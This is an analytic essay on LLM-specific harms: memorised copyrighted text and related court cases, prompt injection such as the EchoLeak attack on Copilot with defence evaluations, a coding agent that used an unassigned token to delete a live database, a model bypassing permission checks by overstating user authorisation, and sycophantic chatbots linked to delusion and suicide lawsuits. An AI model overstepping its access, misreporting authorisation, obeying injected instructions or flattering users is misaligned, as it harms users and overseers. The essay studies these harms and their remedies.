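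A longer prompt reveals more of what a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

Even a passage that rarely comes out can become likely to appear if enough people ask. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 87.1 per cent. Its chance of producing the whole passage is:

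0.871⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001

That is 0.1 per cent, the lowest probability that Cooper and colleagues count as extraction. If n people supply the preceding text and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them gets the exact passage is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a prompt has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a passage from a book word for word, the chance of getting the passage at least once is about 10 per cent in 100 attempts, 63 per cent in 1,000 and 95 per cent in 3,000. These figures apply only to people who supply the right prompt, which most users never will. Someone making thousands of attempts would also need another copy of the book to know which output was correct. However, some methods of choosing the next words can produce such a passage at the first attempt.

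### From privacy to copyright

An LLM that repeats its training data word for word can cause both privacy and copyright problems. Repeating a patient's record can expose private information, while the author of a song can object to a chatbot copying it even though the song is already public. These problems are separate from any complaint that a company collected the data without consent.

On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a copyright case. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued over lyrics by nine German authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) summarises GEMA's argument that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot repeated large parts of them in response to simple requests. The court largely agreed and upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. It rejected a separate claim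 that the chatbot had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The court found copying in both the model and the chatbot's answers (Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). Germany's exception for text and data mining covered copies made while preparing the training data, but not the training itself. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the court also held that a user's simple prompt does not transfer liability from OpenAI to the user. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before a higher court.

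The same month, the UK High Court took a different view of an image generator. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the judge held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by IRIS Merlin, a media law reporting service). She also found that early versions had often generated watermarks because of memorisation and overfitting (JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*). The two findings may be compatible, because a watermark appears on many pictures, while each photograph may appear only once. Getty's appeal was due to be heard in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

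The Munich court kept to its view in a 2026 case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which holds a recognisable copy even though compression has discarded some detail. Memorised copies can therefore come from media generators as well as LLMs.

American courts have said less about memorised output. Two 2025 rulings, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, found that training an LLM can be fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' win against a former competitor in legal research (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark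 Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*), so disputes over copying works to train a model are not unique to LLMs.

### The developers' case

*The New York Times* and other publishers have brought a larger case against OpenAI, over 10.8 million works. The judge had not ruled by early November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI argues, in part, that its models rarely repeat articles and do so mainly when someone tries to make them.

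OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 cases of verbatim repetition, or 0.00012 per cent. It also reports that the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates. The longest passages the brief mentions were 29 and 43 words. In another test, more than 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 of the works contained no repetition. Experts for some of the publishers tried to extract articles using more than 250 million prompts and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of those publishers' works. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) supports OpenAI's approach, arguing that courts should judge outputs under realistic conditions.

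This is strong evidence that few people use ChatGPT to read old news articles. It is weaker evidence about what the models have memorised, because the conversations came from a product trained to refuse such requests. Even a low rate can produce many copies at ChatGPT's scale. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 cases involving these publishers' works alone.

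Average memorisation rates can also hide the works that matter most in court. Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but almost all of *1984*. This variation makes it hard for authors to sue as a group, because each may have to show that a particular model memorised their book.

Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger if simple prompts produce the copy and weaker if it takes thousands of attempts. They also doubt that many people will pirate books this way, since easier methods exist. That is a reasonable reply to a publisher worried about lost sales, but it would not reassure someone whose phone number a chatbot had disclosed, because one short answer is enough to cause that harm.

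### Which remedies carry over

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a trained model. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

In differential privacy, a smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions to the guarantee. Developers usually meet the guarantee by limiting how much each record can change the model during training and adding random noise. The guarantee also limits what an attacker can learn from membership inference.

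Differential privacy works for both predictive systems and LLMs, but the noise it adds makes a model less accurate, especially about rare cases, and training takes more computation. Repeated text also weakens the protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. For 100 copies of the same text, treated as separate records, the limit rises to e^10, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. Differential privacy therefore protects a medical record that appears once better than a novel that appears on hundreds of websites.

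Removing duplicates takes fewer resources than differential privacy and helps with repeated text, which differential privacy protects least. Developers of predictive systems also remove repeated records. But in ordinary text, the same passage may appear with small changes inside thousands of different pages, and finding every copy is difficult. Even after duplicates are removed, a model can memorise a passage that appears only once.

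Output filters compare an answer with a list of protected texts and block it if they match. A predictive system's score contains no passage to block, but its operator can make membership inference harder by showing only the answer and not its probability. Filters cost relatively little because the developer does not have to retrain the model, but they can block legitimate quotations. They also need a list of protected texts, which a developer can compile for song lyrics but hardly for every private phone number. Refusals can stop some copying. GPT-4.1 would not continue past the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues got round Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals.

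Under the Munich ruling, filtering the output would not fully solve OpenAI's problem, because the model would still contain the copy. A filter would help even less with a model that anyone can download and run without it. If such a model counts as a copy of a book, every download might count as another copy.

### A shared cause and a new route

Predictive systems and LLMs share the cause of this harm, since both can retain traces of individual training records. Overfitting explains this retention less well in LLMs, because a model can memorise one book almost completely and still perform about as well, on average, on unfamiliar text as on text it was trained on. A developer who relied on the usual comparison of training and holdout results could easily miss the memorisation.

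An LLM can give any user the text of its training data, while a predictive system gives an attacker only a clue about a record. This new route depends on open-ended output, though music and image generators can repeat their training data too. Differential privacy and removing duplicates carry over from predictive systems, but output filters for protected text do not. The harm is therefore partly new and partly common to machine learning. The new part is larger for copyright, because a predictive output such as a credit score cannot reproduce the text of a novel.

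## Assistants that follow hidden instructions or delete data

A chatbot that invents a court case does no harm until somebody relies on the text. But companies now also connect LLMs to email, files and servers, where software turns the model's output into actions. Developers call these systems agents. An agent can do damage by following instructions that an outsider has secretly given it, or by making a mistake during ordinary work.

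### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email and company documents. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak data by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack began when the employee asked Copilot about a subject mentioned in the email, such as the company's leave policy. Copilot then retrieved the email, followed the instructions in it, and gathered private information for the attacker.

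In prompt injection, an LLM treats text from an outside source as a command. The user is the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, or in cases where hackers use LLMs on purpose.

The EchoLeak attack got past three Microsoft defenses: a classifier to detect emails with hidden instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved sites from which Copilot could load content. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's fix to May 2025, a month before the flaw became public. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, so it is good evidence of a danger but has no known victims.

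### The older attack on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it. In an image, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight. It adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights moves every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the average size of the weights is 0.1, the total rises by:

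10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10

An image that scored −6 now scores 4, and the classifier labels it a cat. Modern image classifiers are more complicated, but many tiny changes can also add up in them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, regard prompt injection as the same kind of problem as adversarial images. In both cases, an attacker searches for an input that makes a trained model fail, and researchers have kept publishing defences that other researchers soon broke. Simple programs find adversarial images better than any person can, but skilled people still write better injections than programs do. One reason is that a program can change a pixel by 1 per cent but has to replace a word outright.

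### Instructions and data in one stream

Someone who fools an image classifier can only choose among its labels. A prompt injection lets the attacker choose the task.

When an employee asks Copilot a question, its software first assembles one long text from the developer's rules, the question and the documents it has retrieved. The model then predicts the next word from all of it:

P(next word | rules, question, documents)

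Nothing in the model's calculation marks documents as information only. Instruction training makes the model likely to do what a request asks, so a request inside a document can have the same effect as one from the user. Developers can label the parts of the input and train the model to give the rules priority. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a document but does not rule it out.

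The software then acts on the output with the agent's permissions. Copilot could read everything the employee could, so an outsider with no access to the company's files could in effect use the employee's access.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this weakness has appeared before in computer security. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and a malicious visitor types text that the database treats as another command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the input separately. LLMs have no equivalent, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information. "Please send Anna the report" is an instruction when the user types it, but only information about what the sender wants when it appears in an email.

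### Training models to resist

Many defences try to make the model itself ignore injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against injections and jailbreaks. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but those reports mostly relied on fixed lists of known attacks. The researchers used adaptive attacks, which they revised after seeing how each defence responded, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that emphasised the user's real request had let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks, but they let through more than 95 per cent of attacks from an adaptive search program.

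*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. It took the most successful attack on each defence and averaged the success rates. For one small model, the average was 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers rarely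 can, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

A low rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in a different, automated test on coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the figure for a hundred would be:

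1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The real figure is well below that, so some cases were probably much harder to attack than others.

Newer models resist prompt injection better on some tests but not on others. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark, but that it came between two earlier models in coding and computer-use tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the company for presenting a decline in the model's ability to block injections under a reassuring headline. Both descriptions can be accurate because they draw on different tests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 called that model its most robust so far on the outside benchmark.

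### Limiting what an assistant can do

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. This limits the damage even when a model follows an attacker's instructions.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes a dangerous combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot needed all three. Willison also notes that researchers had already found similar attacks in a dozen products, but those attacks required the user to click a link.

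An older rule from computer security, the Biba integrity model, shows how software can enforce such a limit without relying on the LLM's judgement. Give every text the agent reads a trust level t, and every action a a required level r(a). The software allows an action only if:

min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) ≥ r(a)

Suppose company documents have trust level 2, email from strangers has level 1, and sending data outside the company requires level 2. Once Copilot reads a stranger's email, the lowest level among the things it has read is 1. It can still answer the employee's question, but it cannot send data outside the company, whatever instructions the email contains.

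Under the rule, an agent that handles customers' email could not reply to a customer without a person's approval, and the levels are wrong if a user pastes in text from a stranger. CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from and who may receive it, completed 77 per cent of tasks in its developers' tests, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. In those tests, it blocked every injection of the kind it was designed to stop.

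Two studies from 2026 give conflicting results on permission limits. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each action against a list of permitted ones, on agents with separate tools for jobs such as email and banking. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents a command line, which can do almost anything on a computer. They planted 56 kinds of attack in the files and other material that agents encountered during 40 tasks. They also tested Meta-SecAlign, a pair of models trained to resist injections.

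| Study | Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Training (Meta-SecAlign, 8 billion parameters) | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Training (Meta-SecAlign, 70 billion parameters) | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Permission limits (Progent, adapted, on GPT-4o-mini) | 46.5% | 43.0% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Permission limits (Progent on Qwen2.5-7B) | 25.8% | 4.2% |

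Training looks better than limiting what an agent can do in the INFUSE tests. Neither Progent nor a simplified version of CaMeL clearly reduced attacks on any of five models, and Progent cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 54 to 17 per cent. But Nguyen and colleagues had to adapt both systems to a command line and do not claim that the result applies to other versions. Such limits may also be harder to set on a command line, because the same command can serve the user's task or the attacker's, than for email, where an agent can be allowed to read messages but not send them.

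The attacks in INFUSE were also fixed in advance, which makes training look more effective than it is. Narisetty and colleagues report that, in tests by Nasr and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign failed 96 per cent of the time against adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues also wrote an attack specifically to beat Progent, and it succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. That is encouraging but limited evidence, since they used one weak model and one attack template.

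*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports using controls outside the model. Its adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. However, the test used secrets planted in advance, which a filter can search for more easily than confidential information in a company's email.

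The sensible course is to use both. Training reduces the number of successful attacks, and well-chosen limits reduce what a successful attack can do.

### Why prompt injection is specific to LLMs

Prompt injection exploits a flaw new to language models, which receive instructions and data in a single stream. This is why Copilot can follow instructions in an email. Predictive systems do not have this flaw. If a loan applicant types an instruction into the income field, a credit model will reject it or misread it as a number, but will not carry it out. Adversarial examples also rely on inputs crafted by an attacker, and defences against them also have a poor record, but they do not exploit this flaw.

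The method of attack is also new, because it depends on the agent being open-ended. An attacker can put an instruction in any text the agent might read, and can ask for anything the agent is able to do.

The usual remedies for predictive systems work badly here. Testing on known cases made weak defences look strong, and training cannot cover every way of wording an instruction. Human review also fails if the agent's answer looks normal and the evidence is deep in a long log. Limiting the agent's permissions is more promising, but that remedy comes from ordinary software security, not from predictive systems.

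Prompt injection is therefore an LLM-specific harm in the sense that it is new to machine learning, though not to security engineers. Nasr and colleagues view it as the same problem as adversarial examples, which would make it a mixed harm.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small software company, lost its database without being attacked. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. Atherton lists the case as Incident 1469 in the AI Incident Database and notes that the agent had been working on a staging environment, a separate copy for testing.

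The database was on the servers of Railway, a hosting company. In Railway's report on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token, in effect a password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. The agent used it to send a deletion command, which Railway's system carried out at once. Someone who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The backups also seemed to be gone, but Railway later recovered all the data.

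The founder and the host each have an interest in who is blamed, but they agree on the main events. Live Science based its headline on the agent's "confession", which adds little evidence because an LLM's account of its own mistake can be fluent but false.

Atherton lists similar reports. A Claude Code agent reportedly deleted the infrastructure, database and backups of the site DataTalks.Club. Google's Antigravity reportedly wiped a user's whole drive while trying to clear a project's temporary files, and Claude Cowork allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop.

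### Goals that leave something out

Programs that learn from rewards have long done damage by pursuing badly specified goals. A program rewarded for points in a racing game may learn to circle the place where bonuses reappear and never finish the race. A trading program rewarded for quick profits may take risks that eventually cost far more than it earned. In both cases, the designer left something out of the reward that a person would have taken for granted.

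The PocketOS deletion resembles these cases because nobody asking for a repair to a test copy thinks to add "without deleting the live database". Abdelwahab writes that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. But he also says that agents often fail to distinguish live systems from test ones. If that happened here, the deletion was a factual mistake rather than the result of an incomplete instruction. The public accounts do not establish which explanation is correct. Both problems also occur in predictive systems, which misclassify things and act on incomplete goals, as the hospital score did.

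The racing program settles on its strategy over thousands of games, so a developer who watches it play will see the fault. A trading program can only trade, and its owner can cap the amount. The PocketOS agent could do much more. It found a token it hadn't been given for the task and wrote a command that nobody had reviewed. An ordinary script could also have deleted the database, and Railway's system treated the agent's command like one from a script. But a programmer writes a script in advance, so a colleague can read it before it runs.

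Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found that in rare cases the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with the checks switched off. The company says these cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored and that the model was trying to finish the user's task. That could still mean up to 1,000 cases in ten million outputs, so access limits have to hold even when an agent tries to get round them.

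The remedies for accidental deletion are old. An access token with narrower permissions could have kept the agent out of the live database, and requiring a person to approve deletions could have prevented the loss. Both measures also protect against a faulty script or a tired engineer, the closest alternatives to the agent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software. A delay also helps without anyone having to predict the mistake.

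Accidental deletion by an agent is therefore a mixed harm. Its cause and remedy are familiar, but an agent's open-ended actions create a new way for it to happen. A delay that lets a company restore deleted files would not have been enough against EchoLeak, because the company cannot take back a file that an attacker has already read.

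## Chatbots that reinforce delusion and self-harm

A chatbot may harm the person talking to it even if, unlike an agent, it cannot act through other software. The most serious claims concern people who died by suicide, or became deluded, after long conversations with ChatGPT or with a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character. By early December 2026, no court had decided whether a chatbot caused harm in any of the main American cases.

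### What the lawsuits have established

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the companion service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether the law offers a remedy. The judge treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design features and was not prepared to call its output protected speech, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question of whether a chatbot is a product as still open, perhaps because the ruling was preliminary.

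In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave both sides 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The court never ruled on whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

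Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. They also allege that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also says the complaint quoted his chats selectively (OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025)). The number of times ChatGPT recommended help does not settle the dispute, because it could also have given harmful replies.

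In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), a judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others, against the family's wishes, and paused them all until a new judge took charge. In November, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

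The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots led people to firmly believe outlandish ideas, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). These accounts are from people who came forward, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. In one lawsuit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. A federal judge let the case continue in April 2026, but the ruling concerned its overlap with a state lawsuit, not the cause of the deaths (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

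### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them whether or not they are right. A sycophantic chatbot may withdraw a correct answer when the user objects, or repeat the user's mistake. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) traces this tendency to training on human feedback, because people sometimes prefer a flattering reply to a true one, and the reward models that developers train to predict those preferences sometimes score the flattering reply higher.

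Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Developers commonly give each reply a reward r, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over a candid one 55 per cent of the time. The difference in reward is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. During reinforcement learning, a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by:

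e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

With β = 0.1, that factor is about 7.4, so a model that was equally likely to give either reply before training would flatter the user 88 per cent of the time afterwards. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, but the calculation shows how a model can become much more flattering than its raters asked for.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days. It described the model as "overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in Lawdragon, 2026). OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in the usual tests. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Adam Raine died before the release,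 so the update cannot have contributed to his death, though the families allege that ChatGPT was already too agreeable.

### Experiments on sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how sycophancy affects ordinary users. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Forum votes are a reasonable guide to what a frank outsider would have said, though they don't prove who was right.

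The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who received either sycophantic or more critical replies about a conflict. The changes below compare the first group with the second:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
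| Their own past conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more eager to use it again, which gives developers a reason not to fix it. In an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which suggests how the effect may work.

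This is good evidence that sycophancy changes people's judgement, but it covers only one conversation about a fairly minor conflict. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not what they did. They also compared two kinds of chatbot, so some of the gap may exist because the critical replies persuaded people to apologise.

Two studies deal more directly with false beliefs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* uses simulations to argue that even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence can be led into a delusion. A simplified calculation shows why agreement is dangerous when people mistake it for evidence:

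new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a man gives a strange theory a 1 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. If he treats each supportive reply from a chatbot as evidence that doubles the odds, then after ten replies the odds are 1,024 to 99, and he is 91 per cent sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the theory was true, its replies gave him no evidence for it.

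Longer studies are less conclusive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for several weeks as they discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot. Participants consistently felt good during the conversations but did not gain the intellectual humility or closeness to the people around them that human support typically brings.

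### Evidence on causation

People who are already ill or lonely may turn to chatbots more than others do, which makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot harmed them. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use. The assigned kind of use had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Loneliness may have led to the heavier use instead of resulting from it. The trial also could not show how people would have fared without a chatbot, because everyone in it used one.

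The number of users also makes individual deaths hard to interpret. In their court petition, the families put ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025. At the national suicide rate of roughly 14 per 100,000 a year, about 9,500 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have told ChatGPT about their distress, since OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But if ChatGPT raised that number of deaths by 1 per cent, about 95 more people would die each year, too few to stand out in national statistics.

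An earlier illness also does not rule out harm from a chatbot. One plaintiff with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened delusions he already had (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). If so, his illness explains why the chatbot's agreement was so dangerous for him. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users discussing sycophancy online thought isolated people and those with mental health problems were most at risk, though many users found the flattery merely irritating.

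Some people report that chatbots helped them. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts, but the survey had no comparison group. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults either to use Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to join a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had improved more in the Therabot group. This result is weak evidence about ChatGPT, because clinicians helped to build Therabot and staff monitored its conversations.

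On this evidence, sycophancy can distort people's judgement and plausibly worsens some delusions. No one has proven that it caused any particular death.

### Molly Russell and recommender systems

Among predictive systems, recommenders are the closest parallel to these chatbots. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In the last six months of her life, she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. At the 2022 inquest, the coroner concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that algorithms had selected some of this material without her asking for it, and that the material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. An inquest does not decide legal liability, but none of the chatbot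 cases described above has produced a comparable finding.

A recommender predicts how a person will respond to each available post or video and shows the ones with the highest scores. A simple version might use:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × expected viewing time

The company chooses the weights, w₁ to w₃. The formula doesn't measure whether the content is good for the viewer, and a distressed teenager who looks at sad posts will see more of them. The hospital score had a similar fault, because it predicted cost when it should have predicted illness.

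A chatbot's reward model has the same weakness, because it is also a predictive system and people may like replies that are bad for them. But approval of a reply is a different target from time spent on an app. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that it used sycophancy and imitated emotion to increase engagement, much as states had accused Meta of manipulating users (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The withdrawn update shows only that rewarding approval can make a model sycophantic, even if nobody intended it.

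Unlike a chatbot, a recommender can only show someone posts that already exist. If a woman believes that her neighbours send coded messages with their curtains, a recommender will have no videos about those neighbours to show her, but a chatbot can discuss them with her for hours. Because each reply is new and private, a moderator cannot remove it for everyone the way Instagram can remove a post. A chatbot with a memory can also bring up her earlier fears and appear to know her.

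The importance of apparent care is less certain. The families blame human-like expressions of empathy for making people dependent, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, agreement influenced people's judgements even without a warm tone, and adding warmth made no significant difference. Warmth may matter more over months than in a single reply, but the experiment could not test this.

### Remedies old and new

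Some remedies for recommender systems, such as risk assessments and age checks, also suit chatbots. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess risks to users' mental health, and Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to protect children from content that encourages self-harm. The EU law also makes the largest platforms offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. A comparable measure for chatbots, turning off memory, would not stop a chatbot from agreeing with a delusion in the current conversation.

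Social media and chatbot companies can both face lawsuits over the design of their products. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users (SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*). Social media companies can often defend themselves with Section 230, a US law that protects them from many claims over what other people post. AI companies may try the same defence, but it fits them less well because their own models write the replies.

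California had to write separate rules for chatbots in SB 243, which has been in force since January 2026. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That could include ChatGPT, although bots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt. Operators must publish and follow a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring at-risk users to crisis services. They must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it human. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

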